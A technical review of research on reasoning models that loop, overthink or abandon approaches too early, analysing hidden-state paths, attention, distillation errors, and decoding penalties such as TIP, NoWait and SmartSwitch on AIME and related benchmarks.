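Across eight models, the method gave a warning before the text began to repeat in 64% to 76% of looping traces. The average lead was 37 to 51 sentences, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also gave false warnings in 24% to 34% of traces without loops. Without the requirement that the sum stay high, it caught 72% to 86% of loops early, but the false warning rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

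The test data had roughly equal numbers of looping and normal traces, but loops are rare in ordinary use. For DeepSeek's 7B model, the system caught 74% of loops early and gave false warnings on 24% of normal traces. If those rates held on AIME 2025, where 6.7% of that model's traces ended in statement loops, more than four in five warnings would be false. The hidden states change before many loops begin, but the signal is too weak to justify stopping a trace automatically.

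### How attention may sustain a loop

Duan and colleagues explain loops through attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to compute a new state. In both models they examined, attention concentrated on the beginning of the text and on the most recent tokens. Once the recent text consists of repetitions, the model draws mainly on those, which makes another repetition more likely, and each new repetition adds to the recent text.

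A proposed trigger for statement loops is a word such as "but" or "wait", after which the text could continue in many ways. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal traces, these words were most frequent just before repetition began and received the most attention there. A calculation with a periodic result, such as a recurring decimal, usually triggers numerical loops.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational. A word that appears more often will usually receive more attention in total, and the researchers say that the focus on recent tokens also occurs in normal generation. To show that attention causes the loops, researchers would need to change it and see whether the loops stop. The distinction between starting and sustaining a loop has some independent support. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that attention heads, the separate units that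 carry out attention, contribute differently to the first repetitions than to later cycles.

### Loops as errors in learning

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) look for the cause of looping in training. They sampled 20 responses to each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025 at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. A looser threshold of ten tokens repeated ten times raised QwQ-32B's looping rate under greedy decoding from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected across the models were harmless, such as a formula the model used repeatedly.

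All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, and looping largely disappeared at high ones. Under greedy decoding, the rate for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models was 76% at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on QwQ-32B's traces, looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. It looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

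The main evidence for this explanation is that the student loops more often than its teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the extra loops must come from errors in what it learned. Pipis and colleagues propose two ways such errors could cause loops.

One is *risk aversion*. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student cannot tell which of five possible steps is correct, it divides the 70% among them and gives each a probability of 14%. Restating the fact still has 30%, so it becomes the likeliest choice, and a greedy model makes that choice again and again. More generally, with $n$ indistinguishable steps and a probability $p$ of restating, this happens when

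$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

To test the idea, the researchers trained a small model on a maze-like task in which one of five branches from a central point leads to the goal. The training examples had a 30% chance of returning to the start at each step. Under greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the central point, and it reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice of branch. Adding some exploration of wrong branches to the training examples made higher temperatures more effective. At a temperature of 1, this version reached the goal 72% of the time, but its paths were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's because randomness broke the loops but did not help the model learn which branch to take.

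The other possibility is that a model repeats the same small errors. In a version of the task where the teacher picks branches at random, the student developed slight preferences, and its favorite branch stayed the same between consecutive visits to the central point 80% of the time. Under greedy decoding, it kept returning to wrong branches it had already tried, and it reached the goal only 44% of the time. Here a higher temperature raised success to about 99%, with paths as short as the teacher's. Training the student to favor unvisited branches also stopped the loops.

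One experiment connects the maze to real reasoning, which is more complicated. The researchers cut an AIME trace by OpenThinker3-1.5B just before its final loop and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's five did. In sets of 50 continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 found a key insight in one of the student's and 34 of the teacher's. The experiment covers only one problem, but it fits the risk-aversion account well because the same text trapped the student but not the teacher.

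### Where the two studies disagree

Duan and colleagues report no significant relationship between looping and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But Duan's figures suggest that both are related to looping when the two kinds of loop are counted separately. At a temperature of 0.6, statement loops fall from 44.9% to 37.1% to 36.0% as DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models get larger, and from 10.4% to 5.4% to 4.3% in the Qwen3 family. Numerical loops rise with size in Qwen3, which hides the trend in the total. Four of the five models that DeepSeek distilled also have far more statement loops than the other reasoning models. The exception, a later model based on Qwen3-8B, has 6.3%, so distillation doesn't always cause loops.

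Both studies find that higher temperatures generally reduce looping. For DeepSeek's 7B model, statement loops on LoopBench fell from 61.4% at a temperature of 0.1 to 3.9% at 1.0. But numerical loops in Phi-4-reasoning rose from 19.7% to 38.9%. The studies' looping rates on AIME are hard to compare because Duan and colleagues also penalized tokens that had already appeared, while Pipis and colleagues did not. This penalty discourages loops.

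### How much overthinking consists of loops

Some loops begin after the first correct answer, and only these count as overthinking. In one LoopBench trace, Qwen3-32B had to work out which of twelve people were lying. It found two solutions, one with five truth-tellers and one with four, and both are valid when checked against the twelve statements. Because the model assumed there was only one solution, it concluded that it had made a mistake and kept repeating the same paragraph about trying another approach. Pipis and colleagues found a simpler case in Phi-4-reasoning, which often gave the correct answer and then repeated a remark about how it would format it. This may be why the model looped more on easy problems than on hard ones.

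Such extreme loops are only a small part of overthinking. Qwen3-32B looped on none of the AIME 2025 problems at a temperature of 0.6, and the highest rate for any model at that setting was 10%. By contrast, nearly half of the reasoning tokens in Min and colleagues' tests came after the model had settled on its answer. Most redundant checking does not repeat text word for word. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) therefore looks for passages that closely resemble earlier ones in meaning, and it finds many in reasoning traces. It is unknown whether the hidden states return to the same regions during these looser repetitions, and we can't infer this from their near-perfect similarity inside verbatim loops.

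### Telling a useful return from a trap

The two kinds of return should differ in several ways.

| Feature | Useful return | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Since the last visit | The model has a new result or has ruled something out | Nothing has changed that affects the next step |
| Where reasoning resumes | At a point that may still lead to the answer | At a point the model has already found to be wrong |
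| What follows | A new step | The same sequence of steps |
| States on successive visits | Clearly different | Increasingly similar |
| Next token | Several plausible choices | One nearly certain choice |

The last two differences are the easiest to measure, but they become clear only once the text starts to repeat. The first two matter earlier and depend on the content of the reasoning. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) uses one of these first two to define a loop as repeatedly resuming from a point the model has already found to be incorrect. These loops appeared in a substantial share of failed AIME 2025 traces and were less common in larger models. The count covers only failed traces, so it does not show how often successful traces loop and then recover.

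There is much less evidence for the "useful return" column than for the other. Duan and colleagues compared loops with normal reasoning in general, not with returns that helped. A direct test would require collecting traces in which the model goes back to an earlier approach, labeling whether each return leads to progress, and comparing the hidden states at the moment of return. Those states would have to come from the model that wrote the trace, because the experiment with OpenThinker3 and its teacher suggests that a text that traps one model may not trap another.

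## Underthinking: whether changes of approach are jumps

In a loop, the hidden-state path stays among states it has already visited. If each approach to a problem has its own region, underthinking should instead take the path to new regions. The path would move little while the model worked on one approach, then make a large move when the model switched. A series of these large moves with no consistent direction would be the scattered jumps of the third hypothesis.

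### Measuring a jump

Single moves between tokens are too noisy to show this, so it is better to compare averages. Take the average state over the last 50 tokens before a sentence boundary and over the first 50 after it. The gap at the boundary is

$$g = \|\bar{z}_{\text{after}} - \bar{z}_{\text{before}}\|$$

The jump hypothesis predicts a larger $g$ at switches than at ordinary sentence boundaries. It also predicts that $\bar{z}_{\text{after}}$ lies far from all earlier states, not only the most recent ones, because a large gap that ends near an old state is a revisit rather than a jump.

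Directness is a poor substitute for this measurement because scattered jumps can make a path more direct. In the invented paths below, ordinary moves have length 1 and each jump shifts the center of the region by 3. Jumps to new regions are all at right angles to one another.

| Path of 100 moves | Directness |
|---|---|
| Hovers in one region | 0.01 |
| Hovers, with nine jumps to new regions | 0.08 |
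| Hovers, with nine jumps back and forth between two regions | 0.03 |

Jumps to new regions move the end of the path away from its start, even if they go in unrelated directions, while jumps back and forth mostly cancel out.

### Separating a switch from its wording

A word such as "Alternatively" changes the hidden state by itself. A large gap after it may only mean that the model started a sentence with an unusual word, so researchers need to compare four kinds of boundary.

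| | The approach changes | The approach stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **With a switch word** | "Alternatively, use coordinates" | "Alternatively, write 12/16 as 3/4" |
| **Without one** | "Let me think about the coordinates" | "So the next angle is 40°" |

If changes of approach are jumps, the gap should be larger in the left column than in the right column in both rows. The comparison in the first row is already feasible, because the original underthinking study used a language model to classify whether each use of "alternatively" really started a new approach.

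Switches without a switch word are harder to find. *SteadyThought* describes one in a problem about regular polygons, where the model switched from angles and arcs to coordinates. Its method marks a switch when entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is high on both sides of a paragraph break. It sets the threshold so that at least 80% of the marked breaks are real switches. This works for collecting training data, but it would bias a geometric test. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final hidden state, so selecting switches by entropy also selects certain hidden states. A geometric study should find its switches from the text alone.

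### Separating a premature switch from a sound one

Even a confirmed jump would not show that the model left an approach too soon. *SmartSwitch* (2025) notes that switching is not a fault in itself, since a model needs to switch when an approach isn't working. The study still uses a length threshold of 100 tokens to identify underthinking, and finds more of it on harder problems and in incorrect answers. But the length of a thought doesn't show whether the approach was promising. Thoughts 2 and 3 of the invented trace are both shorter than 100 tokens, and the model was right to leave them.

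Accuracy does not settle the matter either. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that about 7.6% of 723,200 traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B contained a shift in reasoning. These traces were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for the rest, but hard problems could cause both the shifts and the errors. The measured frequency of shifts also depends heavily on how they are defined. Under this study's strict definition, at most 0.25% of DeepSeek-R1's traces contained a shift, although the original underthinking study found that R1 switched often.

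A better way to identify a premature switch is to make the model continue the approach it abandoned. *SteadyThought* gives the model the question and one abandoned thought, then lowers the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "however" almost to zero. If the model reaches the correct answer, the thought counts as promising.

This procedure can make a thought seem better or worse than it is. A capable model might ignore a useless thought and solve the problem from the beginning, which would make the thought look promising. To detect this, researchers could also have the model answer from the question alone, with the same words suppressed, and check whether including the thought raises its success rate. A good approach could also fail because a model that can't write "but" or "wait" may be unable to correct a small slip.

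### Movements between exploration and reflection

Jiang and colleagues come closer to measuring the path at a change of approach. Besides building their detector of wrong answers, they assigned each point in a trace to one of three states: exploration (trying an approach), reflection (doubting or rechecking) or certainty (drawing conclusions). They then calculated how often each state follows another.

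| From one state to the next | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration to reflection | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Exploration to certainty | 0.16 | below 0.05 |
| Reflection to certainty | 0.13 | below 0.05 |
| Certainty to certainty | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Certainty to reflection | about 0.25 | 0.51 |

Curvature also changed most in moves from exploration back to reflection (0.042), followed by moves from certainty to reflection (0.031). Displacement changed most when the model moved from exploration to certainty (0.076), and next most when it stayed in certainty (0.050).

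This pattern looks like back-and-forth movement rather than scattering. In one incorrect trace on a probability problem, the model makes an assumption, flags possible double counting, tries combinations, and then flags those as doubtful too. Jiang and colleagues describe its path as "trapped" in a local region, whereas the jump hypothesis predicts that it would reach new ones. The displacement figures don't support jumps at changes of approach either, since the largest displacements accompany conclusions.

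The curvature figures are ambiguous because they also depend on the size of the moves. A move of length 1 followed by a perpendicular jump of length 5 has a curvature of 5, and so do two perpendicular moves of length 0.2. A peak could therefore mark the start of a jump or a moment when the path barely moves.

### How the three states were labeled

The labels themselves are a more serious problem. Jiang and colleagues wrote a list of words for each state. The exploration list includes "but", "alternatively" and "different approach", the reflection list includes "wait" and "reconsider", and the certainty list includes "therefore", "first", "then" and "next". At every token, they used the matrix $W_U$ to turn the final-layer hidden state $h_t$ into next-token scores. The score for state $c$, with word list $S_c$, is the highest score of any word on its list:

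$$A_t^{(c)} = \max_{w \in S_c}\,(W_U h_t)_w$$

The state with the highest score becomes the label. A label therefore records which of the listed words the model is closest to writing next. There is no label for "none of these", so even a token in the middle of a long multiplication must be labelled as exploration, reflection or certainty.

The transition rates suggest that these labels change far too quickly to represent approaches. Each step here is one token, so by the formula for the length of verification runs, a run of certainty lasts an average of about 1.6 tokens in correct traces and 1.2 in incorrect ones. A thought usually lasts dozens or hundreds of tokens.

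The lists also match the names of the states only loosely. "First" and "next" put steps in order without expressing certainty, and "but" can introduce a doubt as easily as a new idea. In the published examples, a sentence that begins with "But" is labeled reflection and one that begins with "First" is labeled exploration, although each word is on the list for a different state.

The labels and the geometry also come from the same hidden states, which Jiang and colleagues multiply by the same matrix both to assign labels and to measure distances. A label can change only if the word scores change, and a change in those scores counts as movement, so some link between labels and movement is built in. This link doesn't explain why one transition has more curvature than another, but it makes the comparison much weaker evidence than it would be if the labels had been assigned from the text.

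### Strategy shifts and more direct paths

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* does use labels based on the text of the traces. Three small language models sorted the sentences into six kinds of behavior, including strategy shifts, uncertainty monitoring (expressions of doubt), self-correction and verification, and each sentence received the majority label. The models had no information about the problem's difficulty, whether the answer was correct, or the hidden-state path.

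They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and disagreed most often about whether a sentence corrected an error or changed the strategy. One judge, Gemma-2-9B, can process only about 8,000 tokens at once. One model's traces averaged around 40,000 tokens in the steering test, so this judge could not have processed a typical trace from that model in one pass.

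Gjølbye and colleagues used the labels to examine their main finding on Codeforces, that reasoning models' paths are more direct on harder problems after a correction for length. Their indirect-effect analysis asks how much of this relationship runs, statistically, through a behavior such as strategy shifting. In the standard form of such an analysis, with every quantity corrected for length, there are two equations:

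$$\text{shifts} = a\cdot\text{difficulty} + \text{error}$$

$$\text{directness} = c'\cdot\text{difficulty} + b\cdot\text{shifts} + \text{error}$$

The indirect effect is $ab$, the direct effect is $c'$, and the reported proportion is $ab/(ab+c')$. When the two effects have opposite signs, the proportion exceeds 100% if the indirect effect is larger in magnitude and is negative if the direct effect is larger. For example, an indirect effect of 0.29 and a direct effect of −0.09 give 0.29/0.20, or 145%.

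| Reasoning model | Strategy shifts | Expressions of doubt | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82% | 98% | −24% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71% | 91% | −32% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 145% | 141% | −7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 135% | 127% | −9% |
| QwQ-32B | 28% | 12% | −27% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 30% | −6% | 85% |

In the four models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the intervals for strategy shifts and for doubt exclude zero. Because these models share a teacher, their results are not independent confirmations. For QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the intervals for strategy shifts include zero, and in Phi-4-Reasoning verification accounts for the relationship instead. The percentages in the columns also overlap. For the 7B model, strategy shifts and doubt together account for 180% of the relationship, presumably because they tend to occur in the same traces.

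Paths with more shifts tend to be more direct, which does not necessarily contradict the idea that switching scatters the path. The three invented paths above show that jumps to new regions can also raise directness. The result is therefore consistent with such jumps, but also with an explanation that involves no jumps.

The analysis also does not show that shifts cause the direct paths. The labels and the paths come from the same text, and a sentence announcing a new strategy can move the hidden state through its wording alone. Some types of programming problem may require more shifts and produce straighter paths for unrelated reasons. The timing also casts doubt on a causal link, because the relationship between difficulty and directness is already present in the first tenth of the trace, while the shifts occur throughout.

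To remove differences between problems, Gjølbye and colleagues also split each trace into 100-token windows and compared the directness of windows with many and few strategy shifts within the same trace. The difference was significant in five of seven models, but small, and they do not report its direction. DeepSeek's 32B model showed no significant difference ($p = 0.35$), although it has the highest proportion for strategy shifts in the table. In that model at least, the relationship seems to come from differences between problems rather than from what the path does at a shift.

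They also extracted a direction for strategy shifting from the 7B model's hidden states and mapped it into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The mapped direction had almost no correlation with the actual rate of shifts in that model (0.03), and steering along it had no consistent effect. The direction may still represent strategy shifting in the model it came from.

### Regimes of movement

A change of approach might alter how the path moves instead of how far. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, modeled this possibility. They recorded the final-layer state at the end of each sentence and assumed that the path is always in one of four hidden *regimes*, each with its own rule for the next move. With $h_t$ as the state after sentence $t$ and $Z_t$ as the current regime,

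$$h_{t+1} = h_t + V\left(M_{Z_t}V^\top h_t + b_{Z_t}\right) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad P(Z_{t+1}=j \mid Z_t=i) = T_{ij}$$

The matrix $V$ contains the 40 directions in which the path varies most, which account for about half of the variance. The part in brackets is the *drift*, the move predicted from the current position and regime. The *noise* $\varepsilon_t$ is the rest of the move, and its typical size and direction also depend on the regime. The table $T$ gives the chance of passing from one regime to another.

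Carson and Reisizadeh measured fit with $R^2$, the share of variation in the next state that a model predicts. They report 0.68 for the full model in one place and 0.74 in another, compared with 0.51 for a single linear rule. In the tests that gave 0.74, a version with one regime reached 0.58, and a version with four regimes, each with a constant drift, reached 0.35. Knowing the path's current position therefore improves prediction more than knowing its regime.

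The gain from regimes may also be overstated. Carson and Reisizadeh inferred the regime with forward-backward inference, which normally uses later states as well as earlier ones. If the inference used the state they were trying to predict, the test was partly circular.

It is uncertain what the regimes correspond to. The researchers found the four regimes by grouping the errors of the single linear rule, so a regime is a set of moves that this rule gets wrong in a similar way. They suggest that the regimes represent systematic decomposition, answer synthesis, exploration and failure loops, but they did not check these names against labeled text.

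They did connect regimes to an outside measure in a separate experiment, in which they inserted misinformation into the reasoning of two models and regularly measured whether the models believed it. A version with three regimes predicted the final belief with 88% and 85% accuracy. However, the changes in this experiment came from inserted prompts, not from a model changing its approach on its own.

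A path can change regime without jumping. For example, a path through the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 changes its rule of movement at 3, but all its moves have length 1. A noisy regime can also produce a large jump without ending.

The data are also poorly suited to studying underthinking. The eight models are conventional, and their traces average only about four transitions between sentences. Carson and Reisizadeh removed all moves below a certain size, including many of the small moves that a jump should stand out from.

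Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, fitted a similar model to reasoning models and their base versions. The chance of staying in the same regime from one sentence to the next rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in the Llama pair. It changed by between −0.01 and +0.05 in the other three pairs, so only one of the four clearly shows the greater persistence claimed in the title. A regime in the reasoning models lasts four to six sentences on average.

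Shuffling the sentences sharply reduced this persistence, so the regimes reflect the order of the reasoning. Harrasse and colleagues also found the differences between reasoning and base models on problems that both had solved, so errors cannot explain the differences. But they interpret the regimes as stages of reasoning, and a model normally moves from one stage to the next while following a single approach.

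Their method is also unsuitable for measuring jumps because, before fitting the regimes, they trained an encoder to place neighboring sentences close together, including the sentences on either side of a switch. The differences between reasoning and base models remained in a control that used more distant sentence pairs, but the control did not measure the moves at switches.

### A direct test

None of these studies measures the hidden states at premature switches, and no direct test seems to have been published. The closest labels come from SEAL, a steering method that *SteadyThought* describes. SEAL sorts thoughts into execution, reflection and transition, but then combines reflection and transition to find one direction in the hidden states, so that direction cannot distinguish a change of approach from a check.

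A direct test could have three steps:

1. **Label the boundaries.** Judges who see only the text sort sentence boundaries into the four kinds in the wording table. The researchers compute the gap $g$ at each boundary from the states of the model that wrote the trace, leaving out the switch word itself.
2. **Test the abandoned approach.** At each switch, the model continues from the full text so far, 16 times with switch words suppressed and 16 times from the sentence that starts the new approach. A switch is premature if staying succeeds clearly more often than leaving. Another 16 attempts from the question alone show whether the abandoned thought helped at all.
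3. **Compare premature and sound switches.** The comparison uses switches from the same problem and from similar positions in the trace. Switches after the first correct answer form a separate group, because they are overthinking.

If the gap is no larger at switches than at other boundaries with the same words, changes of approach are not jumps, at least at the layer tested. If the gap is larger at switches but equal for premature and sound ones, the path shows a change of approach but not whether it was premature. Underthinking would have a geometric signature only if premature and sound switches differed consistently.

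The first step could use existing traces. Gjølbye and colleagues have published about three terabytes of traces with hidden states from five layers, recorded every ten tokens, so a 50-token average on each side of a boundary would include five states. The second step would require running the models again.

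## Penalizing the words that begin a switch or a check

If models lose correct answers by switching too early, making them switch less often should raise their accuracy. The simplest way is to make words such as "alternatively" less likely while the model writes. Some methods do the same to "wait" and similar words to reduce checking. These methods change the hidden-state path only by changing the text, so they may remove the words without removing the switches or checks.

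### The thought switching penalty

Wang and colleagues proposed the thought switching penalty, or TIP, in the paper that first described underthinking. It lowers the model's scores for a set of switch words near the start of each thought. If $z_{t,v}$ is the score of token $v$ at position $t$, the new score is

$$z'_{t,v} = z_{t,v} - \alpha \quad \text{whenever } v \text{ is a switch word and } t - t_0 < \beta$$

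All other scores stay the same. The strength $\alpha$ is the amount subtracted, $t_0$ is the position where the current thought began, and the duration $\beta$ is the number of tokens the penalty lasts. With $\beta = 600$, the penalty covers the first 600 tokens of each thought.

Suppose a model has finished a paragraph and only three words can come next. Each word's probability is proportional to $e^z$, where $z$ is its score. With $\alpha = 3$, the invented scores change as follows.

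| Next word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alternatively" | 3 | 66.5% | 0 | 9.0% |
| "So" | 2 | 24.5% | 2 | 66.5% |
| "Let" | 1 | 9.0% | 1 | 24.5% |

"So" probably continues the current approach. "Let" might too, but it could also begin "Let me think about the coordinates", the unmarked switch described earlier. The penalty makes "Let" 2.7 times as likely because it shifts probability from "Alternatively" to all the other words in proportion to their original probabilities.

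A penalty of 3 divides the odds of a switch word by about 20. A word with a probability of 50% drops to 5%, but one at 99% drops only to 83%. TIP therefore mostly prevents switches when other continuations were also likely.

### Results with and without the penalty

Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 600$ because it gave QwQ-32B-Preview its highest accuracy, 39.8%, on AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. Other settings scored between 35.2% and 39.4% with no clear pattern, so the choice was partly luck. They then tested the chosen setting on other problems, with 32 responses to each. The last column of the table below is calculated from their figures.

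| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Switch words per response | Underthinking score | Score per incorrect response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hard MATH500 | 83.1 → 83.7 | 12.6 → 5.7 | 11.7 → 11.0 | 69 → 67 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6 → 59.1 | 21.1 → 7.3 | 25.1 → 23.2 | 59 → 57 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 → 44.1 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 40.6 → 35.8 | 66 → 64 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 → 64.1 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 19.6 → 17.7 | 51 → 49 |
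| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 → 74.8 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 14.6 → 13.0 | 56 → 52 |

Accuracy rose in all five comparisons, mostly by small amounts. The largest gain, 5.8 points, came in the comparison where the number of switch words fell least. On GPQA, QwQ wrote a third as many switch words, but its accuracy rose by 1.5 points. This makes it harder to attribute the gains to less switching.

The underthinking score here counts every correct response as zero, so it falls whenever accuracy rises. Dividing it by the share of incorrect responses removes this effect, and the remaining drop is at most about four points. When the model still fails, the proportion of its response that comes after the first promising thought is almost the same as without the penalty.

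The drop in switch words is also weak evidence that the model changes approach less often, because the count covers the same words that TIP penalizes. On GPQA the count fell by 65%, but the average gap between switch words grew only from 357 to 433 tokens, so either the traces became much shorter or the remaining switch words came in clusters.

When Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 in the prompt to complete every idea, the instruction had less effect than the penalty. The model still wrote 12.0 switch words per response, and its accuracy fell to 72.4%.

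### Banning the words that begin a check

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, targets overthinking instead. Its method, NoWait, bans a list of words throughout the trace, which is like TIP with a very large $\alpha$ and a penalty that never expires. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "again", as well as "now" and "any", which often have nothing to do with checking. The ban covers every token that contains a listed word, except for unrelated matches the researchers removed by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

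On three mathematics competitions, NoWait shortened the traces of three large reasoning models by 13% to 31% and changed their accuracy by −2.2 to +6.0 points. The losses were larger on EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, where one model's accuracy fell from 34.75% to 27.5% and another's from 32% to 28%.

Three smaller Qwen3 models lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025, compared with 2.2 for Qwen3-32B. Wang, Feng and colleagues attribute the gap to training, since the smaller models learned from another model's traces and may depend on the words in them, while Qwen3-32B learned through reinforcement learning. Model size could explain the gap equally well.

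Models also keep checking their work without the banned words. On one competition problem, Qwen3-32B derived essentially the same algebra five times when no words were banned. Under NoWait, it still discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations, but did each only once.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar ban on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. Traces became 23% to 50% shorter on six mathematics benchmarks, and score changes ranged from −1.7 to +1.8 points. The 8,192-token limit favored the ban, because unpenalized AIME 2024 traces averaged 7,410 tokens and many must have been cut off.

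They attributed 86% of failures without the ban, and 37% with it, to excessive reflection or truncation. Accuracy on MATH500 fell slightly with the ban, from 79.2% to 77.7%, so preventing the endless checks must usually have led to other errors rather than right answers.

### TIP and NoWait on the same problems

*SteadyThought* has the most useful later comparison, which tested both methods on the same four models. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and the average change in length. LiveCode is a set of programming problems.

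| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | LiveCode | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TIP | +0.2 | +2.9 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.3% |
| | NoWait | −1.0 | −5.4 | −2.0 | −3.5 | −42.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | TIP | +1.2 | −3.8 | +0.3 | +9.3 | −1.2% |
| | NoWait | +1.4 | −6.3 | −0.1 | +8.5 | −22.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | TIP | −0.6 | +2.1 | −0.1 | +3.4 | −0.1% |
| | NoWait | −3.8 | −11.2 | −1.1 | +0.7 | −25.5% |
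| Qwen3-32B | TIP | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.8% |
| | NoWait | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +2.8 | −17.7% |

TIP had little effect on accuracy or length. Its largest gain, for Qwen3-8B on LiveCode, may reflect an unusually low baseline, because NoWait and two other methods raised the same score by a similar amount. The stable lengths make it more likely that the remaining switch words in the original GPQA test came in clusters.

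NoWait cut far more text but lowered the three smaller models' AIME scores by 5 to 11 points, while accuracy on easy GSM8K problems hardly fell. Wang, Feng and colleagues also found losses in smaller models. Banning checks seems fairly safe when the model would have been right anyway, but risky on problems where it often needs to correct itself.

Later papers do not always test TIP in its original form. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025), which uses TIP as a baseline, describes it as suppressing "Wait" as well as "Alternatively". In *CyclicReflex*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the penalty once, at the start of the trace, instead of restarting it with each thought. They tested three models on four mathematics benchmarks, and with the penalty, accuracy rose in six of the twelve combinations, fell in two and stayed the same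 in four.

Fan and colleagues also report that TIP helped on hard MATH500 problems and hurt on easy and medium ones. But they sorted the problems by how long the unpenalized answers were and how many reflection words they contained. An answer that happened to go badly would be long, which would put its problem in the hard group. A second attempt at that problem would tend to do better even without a penalty. This probably explains some of the pattern.

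CyclicReflex varies the adjustment during the trace. It adds an amount $\delta(t)$ to the scores of "wait", "but", "alternatively" and similar words. This amount follows a triangular wave between $-A$ and $+A$, so the words become more likely in some stretches and less likely in others. On AIME 2024, the accuracy of DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B rose from 42% to 53%, compared with 47% under TIP, and length hardly changed. The schedule follows the token count, so it doesn't account for whether the current approach is any good.

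### SmartSwitch

*SmartSwitch* tries to prevent only premature switches. While the model writes, the system looks for phrases such as "Alternatively" or "Let me try another approach". When it finds one, a process reward model (a separate model trained to grade steps of reasoning) scores the preceding thought. If the score is above 0.7, the system replaces the start of the new approach with a prompt that begins "Wait, this seems like a promising idea", and the model continues from there. The system intervenes at most three times per problem.

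On one geometry problem from AIME 2025, QwQ-32B without SmartSwitch went through 126 thoughts in 31,812 tokens and answered incorrectly. With SmartSwitch, which returned it to an early idea about the nine-point circle, it reached the correct answer in 22,580 tokens.

Across five models, accuracy rose by 10 to 23 points on AIME 2025 and by 0.6 to 2.0 points on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, the average length changed by −14% to +2%. Judging the thoughts seems to matter, because intervening at every detected switch, up to the same limit, lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 20.0% to 18.9%. But the results depend heavily on the threshold, as seen in the AIME 2024 accuracies.

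| Model | No intervention | Threshold 0.69 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

Moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.69 or 0.71 removes most of the gain and leaves three of the five models less accurate than with no intervention. Scores close to the threshold could explain some of this, since the five scores in the published geometry and parentheses examples all lie between 0.705 and 0.712. But they could not easily explain why each model has the same accuracy at 0.69 as at 0.71.

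The accuracies with SmartSwitch are also all multiples of one-thirtieth, as expected from a single run on AIME's 30 problems, although the paper describes them as averages over 32 runs. If they come from single runs, each could vary by 8 or 9 points by chance. Returning to promising thoughts may well help, but these figures probably overstate how much.

The same paper compares SmartSwitch with TIP, which reached 31.3% with the 1.5B model. According to its appendix, the TIP baseline used the prompt encouraging persistence that Wang and colleagues had tested as an alternative to the penalty. The comparison may therefore not involve the penalty.

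### The path after the first different word

TIP and NoWait change the token scores after the model has computed its hidden state. If a model runs twice on the same prompt with the same random choices, once with a penalty and once without, the hidden states are identical up to the first token that differs. From then on, the states can differ because they depend on the changed text.

Fan and colleagues show such a branch in a problem about circular seating. Without a penalty, the model wrote "Wait, no, in circular permutations", used 32 reflection words in all and answered correctly. With the TIP penalty, it wrote "Now, I need to find one person", used 11 reflection words and answered incorrectly.

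Ding and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into 100 responses that had none, and the probability of another "wait" over the next 20 positions rose a hundredfold. That probability was presumably tiny to begin with, so a second "wait" may still have been unlikely.

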